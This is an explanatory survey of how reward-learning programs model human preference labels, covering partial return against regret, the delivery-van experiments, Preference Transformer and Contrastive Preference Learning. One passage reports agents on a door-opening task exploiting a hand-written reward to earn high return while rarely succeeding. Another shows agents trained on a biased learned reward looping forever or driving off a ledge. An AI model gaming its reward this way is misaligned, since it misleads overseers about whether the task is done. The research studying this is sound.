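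Suppose one policy takes 6 steps to the goal and collects no coins, and another takes 10 steps and collects 6 coins. If the reward is −1 for each step, 1 for each coin and 50 for the goal, the direct policy is worth 44 and the detour is worth 46. If the fitting program changes the reward for each step to −2, they are worth 38 and 36, so the direct policy is now better. The program needs only a few multiplications to compute the new values.

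The algorithm first builds a library of such policies. It draws random weights, finds the best policy for them with a standard planning method and stores the policy's successor features if they are new. It stops after 300 duplicates in a row. For the delivery task on which they gathered human labels, Knox and colleagues obtained 70 reward functions this way. They removed any policy that was optimal under the true reward function, so that the library would not contain the answer.

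During fitting, the program estimates V* in each state as the value of the best policy in the library, and does the same for Q*. It then calculates regret, predicts the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The program approximates the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the best policy, because a strict maximum would make the adjustments abrupt.

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the policies in the library. If every policy in it makes a poor first move from some state, a good first move followed by one of those policies can be worth more than the estimated best value of the state. The estimated regret is then negative, although the proof of identifiability requires that regret never fall below zero. The loss sometimes spiked during fitting, so Knox and colleagues kept the weights with the lowest loss instead of the final ones. They used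 only six features and left the extension to neural networks for later work.

### Tests on 100 grid worlds

To test the models with a limited number of labels, Knox and colleagues generated 100 deterministic grid worlds. The grids ranged from 3 by 5 to 15 by 10 cells, and each contained one goal and varying numbers of good, bad and fatal cells. Each segment consisted of three random actions from a random starting point. The partial-return learner and the regret learner received the same pairs of segments, but each got its labels from a simulated labeller that followed the same model as the learner.

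Each learner fitted a reward function to its own labels, and a planning program found the best policy for it. The researchers then measured how much true reward this policy earned, on a scale where random actions score 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. They counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The number of grid worlds in which each model reached that level was:

| Labels | Partial return | Regret |
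|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 10 | 52 | 66 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 95 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Regret did better than partial return at every size, both with logistic errors and without errors. The differences in average reward were statistically significant except with three labels. These tests included segments that ended early, which favoured partial return. Removing those segments made partial return do worse and did not affect regret.

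The advantage of regret was smaller for longer segments. With error-free labels on segments of 20 steps, the two models performed about equally well, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. This is expected, because a longer segment contains more of the consequences of its early actions, and the models agree completely on episodes that start in the same state and run to the end.

A smaller test added cells that gave one of two rewards at random, with 3,000 labels per grid. The regret model reached near-optimal behaviour in every grid. When the random cells gave a reward of 1,000 or −50, so that entering them was worthwhile on average, the partial return model failed in all ten grids even with logistic errors. Differences this large make errors very unlikely, so the labels were effectively noiseless. When the cells gave 100 or −1,000, the partial return model failed in all ten grids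 without errors but succeeded in all ten with them.

Each learner received labels from a simulated labeller that exactly followed the model the learner assumed, so these tests show how much a learner could gain if people judged that way, not whether they do. The comparison also favours regret, because its simulated labeller uses a solution to the task that gives the best action in every state. Each regret label contains some information from that solution, while the partial-return learner has to learn which actions lead to the rewards.

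Knox and colleagues also gave each learner the other model's labels, and both did worse than with their own model's labels. But the partial-return learner did better with regret labels than the regret learner did with partial-return labels. If that pattern holds more widely, assuming regret when people judge by partial return does more harm than the reverse mistake.

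## 2022 to 2026: experiments on which model predicts human labels

Simulated labellers follow whatever model the researcher gives them, so testing how people judge requires human labels. These tests are difficult because partial return and regret both depend on the reward function, which is usually what researchers are trying to learn. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task, teaching its rewards to the labellers, and checking whether partial return or regret better predicted their labels.

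### A delivery task with known rewards

A van drives around a ten-by-ten grid of streets. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. Every other move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. Entering a cell with a coin adds 1, and entering one with a roadblock subtracts 1. The coins never run out, but a coin at best cancels the penalty for the move, so the best plan from any cell is to drive to the destination.

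Suppose the van drives onto a coin, back off it and onto it again, ending one cell further from the destination than it began. Its total reward is −1, compared with −3 for three moves straight towards the destination, so partial return favours the coin route by 2. But the direct route leaves the van four cells closer to the destination than the coin route does, so regret favours it by 2.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They described the rewards as dollar amounts and told people to maximise the van's earnings. People first drove the van on practice maps, each of which introduced one or two rules, and then for two episodes on the real map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. They could choose the left segment, the right one, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded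 the "can't tell" answers.

They also discarded 93 of the 143 participants. Of these, 58 did badly in a quiz about the rules, and the other 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs. Hitting a sheep is a terrible result under both models, so the second filter doesn't obviously favour either. But 35 of the 85 people who passed the quiz made this mistake, which suggests labels from unfiltered workers would be much noisier.

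Knox and colleagues designed the map so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is often hard to find. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

### How well each score predicted the labels

To test the models, the researchers computed each segment's score from the true rewards and put the differences between paired segments into the logistic link. Partial return and regret each had one fitted parameter, a scale that multiplies all the differences. The researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the labels and measured the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this so that each tenth was the test set once. They also tried a more flexible score with a separate fitted weight for each of the three parts of regret: the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state.

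| Score | Loss with the logistic link | Loss if people sometimes answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin flip) | 0.693 | – |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 0.548 |

The right-hand column uses Christiano and colleagues' change to the link, but with the rate of random answers fitted to the data instead of fixed at 10%. Changing the link left the loss the same to three decimal places, whereas replacing partial return with regret lowered it by 0.047. The link may have mattered so little because the filtering had already removed anyone who had ever preferred hitting a sheep, and such answers are the clearest sign of random slips.

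A forecaster who gives 69% to one option in every pair, and is right 69% of the time, has a loss of 0.62, about the same as partial return. Doing the same with 74% gives a loss of 0.57, about the same as regret, so the gap of 0.047 is about the difference between these two forecasters. With 76%, the loss is 0.55, about the same as the three fitted weights. Partial return achieves about half of the fitted weights' improvement over guessing, and regret achieves about five sixths of it. No model could get close to zero loss, partly because each "same" answer counts as half a vote for each side and so has a loss of at least 0.69.

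Over 1,812 labels, the gap between the two scores adds up to about 85, so the full set of labels is about e^85 times as probable under regret as under partial return. The labels come from only 50 people, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap.

The size of the gap depends on which pairs people saw. The map has nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-move segments, and the researchers picked many because the two models predict different choices on them. This is an efficient way to tell the models apart, but random pairs would probably have produced a smaller gap.

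Regret gives equal weight to the partial return, the value of the last state and the value of the first state, with a minus sign for the first state. The fitted weights were 0.34, 0.32 and −0.18, so the starting position counted only about half as much as it does in regret. People seem to make only a partial allowance for a bad start. If two vans both drive perfectly for three moves, but one starts ten cells from the destination and the other starts four, both have a regret of zero and the regret model predicts an even split. With the fitted weights, about 70% of people would prefer the van that started closer.

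Knox and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on a link function. They looked at pairs in which the first segment's partial return was lower by exactly 1, and separately at pairs in which it was lower by exactly 2. If people judged by partial return alone, nothing else about the segments should affect their choices within either group. But people tended to choose the segment during which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001). This is strong evidence that people care about where a segment starts or ends, though other scores that account for position would also fit the result.

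### Rewards learned from the delivery labels

The researchers then fit a reward function to the labels under each model, without giving the learning program the true rewards. To see how many labels each model needs, they split the data randomly into equal parts and learned a separate reward function from each part.

With shares of about 181 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's average result was higher for all but three of these shares. With shares of about 18, 36 or 91 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in earnings was clearly significant for shares of 36 and 91 labels (p = 0.003 and 0.007) but not for shares of 18 (p = 0.076).

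The researchers also tested the learned reward functions on 100 new maps with the same rewards. The partial-return and regret models did about equally well with the smallest shares of the data and with some of the largest, but the regret model did better at the sizes in between. With the data split into 5 or 20 shares, the partial-return model failed to reach near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model.

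The score with three fitted weights predicted labels best, but the reward functions learned with it did not lead to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with regret in any split of the data. A score that ignored the value of the first state didn't beat regret either.

These results for partial return depend on a second round of data collection, which the researchers ran specifically to help that model. With only the 1,437 labels from the first round, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving 1.

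In the first round, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. Under partial return, this left a constant in the reward undetermined, so the labels could not show whether an extra move costs money or earns it. The second round added pairs in which only one van finished its episode, and pairs made from a single drive, where one copy starts a move or two later and so reaches the end sooner. A preference for the copy that finishes sooner shows that extra moves cost money.

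Removing only the pairs in which a segment ended early returned the score to −12.7. The largest difference between the models was therefore due to which pairs people had judged, and a few hundred well-chosen labels were enough to remove it. An engineer who keeps the partial-return model can also collect such labels, but has to know about the problem first.

### New groups who practised without seeing regret

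*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the practice sessions in more detail and gives a reason to be cautious about the 2022 labels. While people learned to drive the van, the screen displayed their score, the best score possible from the start, the best score still possible after their moves, and the difference between those two best scores. The screen labeled this difference, which is the regret, "opportunity cost". People then answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably invited them to assess the driving and not the earnings.

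This description is of the later paper's own first experiment, but the researchers say that they taught the task by the 2022 procedure. The control group in that experiment may even be the 2022 data. It has 50 people across its two rounds and 375 labels from the second round, which is exactly how many of the 1,812 labels remain after subtracting the 1,437 from the first. (The 2022 paper gives the size of its second round as 311, which doesn't match its own total.)

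The paper's other experiments, which used new participants from Prolific, another recruitment site, provide a cleaner test. During practice, the control groups saw only the partial return, which is the score so far. They then answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" If seeing a number during practice makes people judge by it, these groups should have tended to favour partial return.

In all three control groups, regret predicted people's labels better than partial return did. Picking the segment with lower regret predicted 68.8% of the labels in the first group, while picking the one with higher partial return predicted 53.7%. The figures were 69.9% and 54.8% in the second group, and 72.9% and 60.0% in the third, which judged a different task. Part of the gap may come from ties, because segments of three random moves often have the same partial return, so the model favours neither.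 Failing to predict a choice is still a weakness of the model when people do prefer one of the segments.

Each of these groups had only nine or ten people. Both segments in a pair started from the same cell, so the results could not show whether people fully account for a bad start. The study was not an independent replication, because all four authors had also worked on the 2022 paper. Knox and colleagues already treat regret as the better model of human preferences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The evidence supports this for people who have just learned the rewards of a small grid and can see the whole map. Someone who watches a few seconds of a walking robot has no list of rewards and may have little idea what the best next movement would be.

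### Displaying, teaching and asking for a score

The main aim of the later paper was to find out whether researchers can get people to judge in the way that a learning program assumes. The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed a score next to each segment, they trained people to calculate it, and they reworded the question. In each experiment, one group was steered towards partial return, one towards regret and one towards neither. The table gives the share of labels that each target score predicted if people never made errors:

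| Intervention | Target score | People (steered / control) | Predicted in control group | Predicted in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
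| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying a score had a large effect, although nobody told people to use it. This intervention is only a proof of concept, because a program can display the score only if it already knows the reward function. The groups also judged different pairs, so some of the improvement may come from pairs that were easier to predict. Pairs in which one segment ends early made up 46% of the labels in the group that saw partial return and 41% in the group that saw regret, but 21% in the control group. In many of these pairs, one van reaches the destination and the other doesn't, which makes the choice easy to predict under either model.

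The training experiment avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs. People learned to calculate either the score so far or the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the last state. They practised on other maps, received feedback on their choices and learned how not to choose. In the final question, they had to say which path had the higher value of the score they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a rule when asked, but not that they prefer the paths it ranks higher.

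On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who had learned the partial-return rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while those who had learned the regret rule rated theirs at 6.3. This fits the result from the control groups, where people were already closer to the regret rule without any teaching.

Training people to follow partial return made their labels fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those labels were worse than the control group's. The researchers again attribute this to the undetermined constant, because they had chosen the pairs largely at random and few of them showed the penalty for an extra move. The remedy described above, here 50 artificial labels on pairs in which one van reached the destination early, improved the results for every group.

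In practice, researchers would have to train people on one task and collect labels on another, because they would not know the rewards of the task they care about. To test whether training transfers, the experimenters trained people on the van task and then had them judge a spaceship travelling to Earth, with different rewards for empty space, asteroid fields, gold and debris. Training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret had no measurable effect.

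The researchers suspect fatigue. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated themselves less able to work out the score (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed more with the rule they were taught (6.6 against 4.8). Training in regret also had less room to improve prediction, because regret already predicted 72.9% of the control group's labels. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since the control groups seem to do something like this without calculation.

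The 86.3% for partial return in the new task may be a mistake. The paper gives a p-value of 0.049 for the rise from 60.0%. If each group supplied roughly 500 labels, that p-value would fit a rise to about 66%. The paper also reports that these labels fitted partial return less closely than the control group's labels fitted regret, which is hard to reconcile with figures of 86.3% for partial return and 72.9% for regret.

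Rewording the question is the easiest intervention to use in practice. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the share of labels that partial return predicted by about ten percentage points, a statistically significant change. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect on the share that regret predicted, possibly because people already take "Which path do you prefer?" to be a question about decisions. People's criteria depend partly on the question they are asked, so a model that predicts labels well under one wording may do worse under another.

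In both experiments where steering towards regret did not measurably change the labels, the reward functions learned with the regret model still led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's. Small changes in the labels could conceivably explain this, but chance differences between the groups are at least as good an explanation. The researchers compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test, and each curve is based on labels from nine or ten people.

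### Good decisions and lucky exits

The regret model assumes that people correct for luck, but the delivery task has no randomness, so its labels cannot test this assumption. The later paper treats the regret model without that correction as a separate model, called the change in expected return. It is the partial return plus the optimal value of the last state, minus the optimal value of the first.

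Suppose a van is 12 moves from a destination worth 50, and each move costs 1. It can enter a one-way tunnel in one move and come out either 2 or 8 moves from the destination, with equal probability. Entering the tunnel is worth 44 on average, and driving all the way is worth only 38. The possible first moves then have these scores:

| First move | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
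| Enters the tunnel, comes out at the near exit | +3 | 0 |
| Enters the tunnel, comes out at the far exit | −3 | 0 |
| Drives one cell away from the tunnel | −2 | 2 |

With the logistic link, the change-in-expected-return model predicts that 73% of people prefer driving away over the unlucky trip through the tunnel. The regret model predicts that 88% prefer the unlucky trip, because entering the tunnel was the right decision.

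To see which model people follow, the researchers added tunnels with random exits to the delivery map. Entering a tunnel was the best choice far from the destination but a mistake close to it. Three groups of ten people judged the same kinds of segments, and each group answered a different question.

The results from the control group, which was asked "Which path do you prefer?", did not clearly favor either model. The change in expected return predicted 67.8% of the group's labels and regret predicted 65.9%, a difference of fewer than ten labels if the group gave about 500.

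Changing the question did not produce labels that clearly favoured one model either. Asking which path reflects better decision-making was meant to favour regret, but the share of labels that regret predicted fell to 61.2%. The cross-entropy loss under regret improved slightly, and neither change was significant. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return. The share of labels which that model predicted rose to 69.4%, which was not a significant increase, but the loss under regret improved significantly. The two models probably agree on most of the pairs, so labels that fit one better tend to fit the other better too.

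It is therefore still unclear whether people judge decisions or outcomes when they give this kind of label. Older experiments on outcome bias suggest that luck would influence these labels. A stronger test would focus on pairs like the unlucky trip and the drive away from the tunnel, just as the 2022 study focused on pairs where partial return and regret predict different preferences.

The experiments also do not show what future people imagine after a segment ends. In these studies, every score that includes a future assumes the best possible continuation. *SP3O* assumes that people add the future reward they expect from the policy they are watching, with a limited error in their estimate. Most segments in the later experiments consist of random moves, and a van that kept moving randomly could wander for a long time or hit a sheep. Both assumptions favour segments that end near the destination,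 so a preference for those segments supports both equally. To distinguish between them, researchers could show people a bad driver who happens to stop next to the destination. People who imagine the best continuation would expect the van to arrive, while people who imagine more of the same driving might expect it to turn away.

### Some moments may count more than others

The regret model changes the value of each moment in a segment but still adds the moments up with equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) dropped the equal weights in *Preference Transformer*. They cite psychological evidence that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments, and eye-tracking of video-game players, who take longer and look around more in states where a large reward or penalty is at stake.

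Their score for a segment is

w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + … + wH × rH

where H is the number of steps. The reward r at each step can depend on everything that happened earlier in the segment, and the weight w can depend on the whole segment, including what comes later. The weights add up to 1. If each reward depended only on the current state and action, and every weight were 1, the score would be the partial return.

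Suppose one robot walks normally for three steps and then falls, with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −4. Another stumbles at every step, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and −1. Both have a partial return of −4, so the partial return model predicts an even split. If the fall gets a weight of 0.7 and each step before it gets 0.1, the first robot's weighted score is −2.8. With equal weights of 0.25, the second robot's score is −1. The logistic link then predicts that 86% of people prefer the robot that stumbles.

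A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learns both the rewards and the weights by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels, without being told which moments matter. When an agent then trains on the learned reward, it receives r at each step, without the weights.

Kim and colleagues tested this with labels from real people on simulated robot tasks, including guiding a four-legged robot through mazes, hopping, walking, and moving objects with a robot arm. They learned reward functions from the same labels in three ways, then used recordings of earlier behaviour to train agents on each. The table gives the average results over eight runs, and the results of agents trained on the task's true reward. Results for the robot arm are success rates in percent.

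| Tasks (four of each) | True reward | Partial return | Reward that depends on history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is clearest in the mazes, where Preference Transformer did better than partial return in all four tasks. In the hopping and walking tasks, most of the advantage comes from one hopping task, where agents scored 84.5 with Preference Transformer and 11.6 with partial return. The partial-return scores on that task had a standard deviation of 30 across runs. On the two walking tasks the two methods scored nearly the same, and on one of the robot-arm tasks partial return did slightly better.

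These tests come from a different group of researchers and use more realistic tasks than the delivery grid, but they compare how well the trained agents perform, not how well each model predicts unseen labels. The methods differ in their networks as well as their assumptions about people. The partial-return reward came from a simple network and the history-dependent one from an older type of network with memory, so some of the gain may come from the transformer learning better from the labels. Running the same transformer with all its weights fixed to be equal would help to separate this effect from that of the assumptions about people.

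The comparison doesn't include regret, which might also explain the maze results, since people would presumably prefer a robot that heads for the goal even if the clip ends before it gets there. But nobody taught these labellers a reward function, so the program could learn one that rewards progress at every step, and partial return under that reward would also predict their preference. Teaching labellers a reward function is artificial, but it avoids this ambiguity, so the delivery study is a more direct test of how people score a segment.

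## 2023 to 2026: what is learned when people judge by regret

Regret predicted people's labels better than partial return in the delivery experiments, but most reward-learning programs still assume partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox and colleagues concluded that if the labellers judge by regret, such a program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, A*, which an engineer then mistakes for a reward function.

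The mistake is easy to make because the two models differ only in the number they sum over a segment's steps, and the fitting program is the same for both. The number that best fits people's labels is the reward if they judge by partial return and A* if they judge by regret.

In the grid world where every move has a reward of −1, a program that fits regret labels perfectly would assign 0 to a step towards the goal, −1 to a bump into the wall and −2 to a step away. The usual next stage is to train an agent to maximize this supposed reward.

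### Exact advantages used as reward

If the program has learned A* exactly, this training still leads to the right behaviour. The proof takes four steps:

1. In every state, the best action has an A* of 0 and no action has a positive one. An agent that receives A* as its reward can therefore never earn more than 0 in total.
2. An agent that always picks an action with an A* of 0 earns exactly 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0.
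3. The optimal action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which is A*(s, a) + γ × 0, or just A*(s, a).
4. The best actions are therefore the ones with an A* of 0, and these are also the optimal actions under the original reward.

The discount factor multiplies a zero in step 3, so it makes no difference which one the engineer uses for training.

Learning is also faster with A* as the reward. Under the original reward, an agent ten steps from the goal loses 1 point per move whichever way it goes, so it has to reach the goal and work backwards before it can tell good moves from bad ones. With A*, it loses 2 points if its first step is in the wrong direction and none if it is in the right one.

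This is an extreme case of reward shaping, a technique for giving an agent earlier feedback. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward at each step leaves the best policies unchanged. They singled out V* as a particularly good choice of function. Without discounting or randomness, the reward for a step then becomes r + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is A*.

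Knox and colleagues tested the speed-up in 100 grid worlds with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Agents learned faster from an A* fitted to 100,000 error-free regret labels than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact A*. But picking the action with the highest fitted A* in each state beat all of these without further training, so the reinforcement learning stage is unnecessary if the labels follow regret.

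A* is also a poor substitute for a reward function when the environment changes. Suppose the goal lies straight ahead and someone builds a wall in the way. Under the original reward, the agent loses 1 point for each step it pushes against the wall, so it should walk around. The old A* still assigns 0 to moving straight ahead and −2 to the first step of a detour, so the agent can push against the wall forever without losing points.

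### Errors that stop an agent from finishing

With limited data, the program learns only an estimate of A*, and its estimate for the best action in a state may not be exactly 0. One source of error is that labels on segments of equal length don't determine whether a constant has been added to every value. Suppose every learned value in the grid world is 1.2 too high. A step towards the goal is then worth 1.2, a bump into the wall 0.2 and a step away −0.8. An agent that picks the action with the highest value in each state still walks to the goal. But an agent that treats these values as rewards can bump into the wall forever and earn 0.2 each time, while walking to the goal from three steps away earns only 3.6 in total.

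The opposite error can make an agent end an episode when it should continue. Suppose a patrol robot earns 1 point per step for as long as it keeps moving, and loses 10 if it drives off a ledge, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.999, patrolling forever is worth 1,000, so each patrol step has an A* of 0 and driving off the ledge has an A* of −1,010. If every learned value is 1.2 too low and the robot is trained with these values as rewards, patrolling forever totals −1,200 after discounting and driving off the ledge gives −1,011.2, so the robot learns to drive off.

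Knox and colleagues predict the effect of such errors from loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total under the learned function, the agent can repeat it for unlimited reward and will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish. This bias toward or against finishing hurts when it conflicts with the best policy, but it can help when the two agree, because it may correct errors that would mislead an agent that picks the highest-valued action in each state.

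They tested this in 90 grids of 3 to 10 cells. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to keep going forever in the other 30. They varied the number of labels (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the simulated labeller made errors, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent trained with the learned function as its reward with one that always picked the action with the highest learned value.

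The two agents did equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 fitted the prediction, and in the other two both agents were near-optimal. (The winners are reversed in one of the paper's tables, which contradicts the explanation in the text and is probably a mistake.) The prediction came from a close study of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones, so this is not a fully independent test. Knox and colleagues also do not explain what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given run, so an engineer cannot predict the direction of the bias.

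The remedy is to include segments that run past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This also helps when people judge by partial return. Suppose one segment enters the goal and then rests there for a step, while another takes two steps towards the goal. Both have zero regret, so people choose each half the time. If the learned values are 1.2 too high, the first segment scores 1.2 and the second 2.4, so the model predicts that people choose the first only 23% of the time. Because the labels contradict this prediction, fitting the model to them reduces the error.

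In 30 larger grids, this brought the highest value in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved the agents trained on the learned function, but it did not remove the bias completely. Subtracting the highest value in each state would remove it, but is safe only if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the subtraction produces an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward.

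Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking A* for reward is usually not disastrous if the data include steps after the episode ends, and they suggest that this explains why systems that assume partial return work as well as they do. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments behind it used simulated labellers in small grids. Later work on labellers' beliefs argues that the mistake can do severe harm. Many practical systems also avoid the loop problem in another way, by giving every episode the same length.

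### Fitting a policy without a reward function

Picking the action with the highest A* is simple in a grid with four moves, but a robot arm has a continuous range of movements, which can't be checked one by one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this search by fitting the policy directly to the labels.

Their method assumes that the ideal agent receives a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. At each step it earns r − α ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability it gave to the action it took and α sets the size of the bonus. In a given state, it therefore chooses its probabilities to maximise

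Σ π(a|s) × [Q*(s, a) − α ln π(a|s)]

where Q* includes future bonuses. This is the same problem as in the maximum-entropy derivation of Boltzmann rationality, with α in the place of 1/β, and it has the same solution:

π*(a|s) = e^(Q*(s, a)/α) / Σ e^(Q*(s, b)/α)

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b. Putting this solution back into the first formula gives the value of the state, V*(s) = α ln Σ e^(Q*(s, b)/α). The denominator is therefore e^(V*(s)/α), so

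π*(a|s) = e^((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α) = e^(A*(s, a)/α), or A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a|s)

If α is 1 and the best policy takes three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, their advantages are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. This differs slightly from the 2022 regret model, in which the best action always has an advantage of 0.

The regret model can now predict labels from a policy alone. A segment's score is α Σ γ^t ln π(a_t|s_t), which is α times the discounted sum of the log probabilities of its actions. The difference between two segments' scores goes into the logistic link, and training adjusts the policy to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss.

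Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and a policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the rejected segment 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities within each segment gives 0.20 and 0.02, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.20/0.22, or 91%. Fitting the policy to people's choices makes the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones, without a reward function, an estimate of V* or trial and error. A popular method for training language models is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state.

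Action probabilities must sum to one, so the values of all the actions in a state can't rise by the same constant, and the loop problem does not arise. With the bonus, every policy π is also optimal for the reward function α ln π. The method therefore always learns a valid A* for some task, though with few labels it may be the wrong task.

### When the fitted policy is the right one

Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited labels. A short version of the argument uses pairs of segments that differ only in their last action. The loss is lowest when the policy predicts the right choice rate for every pair. For these pairs, that means the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions in the same state must be the same under the learned policy as under the optimal one. Each policy's action probabilities in a state sum to one, so the two policies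 must be identical.

The result holds only if people judge by this version of regret, with logistic errors. The learner must also know people's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit is difficult to communicate in practice. The labels must cover every kind of segment, too.

Real datasets don't compare every action, so many policies fit them equally well. Suppose a state has actions A, B and C, and the labels compare only A with B. A policy that chooses them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% fits the labels exactly as well as one with 6%, 3% and 91%, because A is twice as likely as B in both. The second policy chooses C 91% of the time, although nobody has compared C with anything.

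To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and a label that prefers A to B, the loss is 0.65 for the first policy and 1.36 for the second. The factor keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, but the modified loss no longer exactly matches the regret model, and the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

### Results on robot-arm tasks

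Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They recorded behaviour from policies that succeeded about half the time and cut it into segments of 64 steps. They then labelled which segment was better using regret estimates from a simulated expert, an agent trained until it always succeeded.

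The "dense" datasets had labels on every pair of 2,500 segments, which makes over three million labels. The "sparse" datasets had 20,000 segments and 10,000 labels. The researchers compared three methods that learned from the same recordings. Supervised fine-tuning imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Preference IQL fits a function to the labels with the partial-return formula, then trains an agent on it as a reward. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks, in percent:

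| Robot's input and labels | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference IQL | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Contrastive Preference Learning has a clear lead when the robot receives exact positions, but hardly any when it receives images and labels are sparse. On images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for Preference IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged about 60% on positions even though it could collect 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

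These results compare two ways of using the same information, not two learners with different targets. With regret labels, Preference IQL estimates A* and then uses it as a reward, which is the mistake that Knox and colleagues analysed, but it still worked fairly well. The results don't test whether people judge by regret, because the simulated expert was designed to judge that way.

Simulated labels can also inherit flaws in the reward used to generate them. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) tested a related method on the same six tasks, again with labels from a trained program. On the door-opening task, its agents earned the highest return of any method but succeeded relatively rarely, because they could exploit the hand-written reward.

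Hejna and colleagues also used the human labels on walking and hopping robots from the Preference Transformer study, with 100 or 500 labels per dataset. There were too few for the basic method, so they first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs. The results were mixed:

| Dataset | Preference IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
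|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, expert data included | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, early training data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, expert data included | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, early training data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

To explain the poor result on walking, they suggest that the labels may not follow regret, since a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, a good result on these datasets would also be weak evidence for regret.

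### Fewer labels and whole segments

The advantage over Preference IQL disappeared when other researchers used far fewer labels. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, ran both methods on ten MetaWorld tasks with 50 or 500 simulated labels. Their recordings came from four policies with different levels of skill, and the labels again followed an expert's advantages. The average success rates in percent were:

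| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded behaviour | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS | 50.8 | 78.3 |

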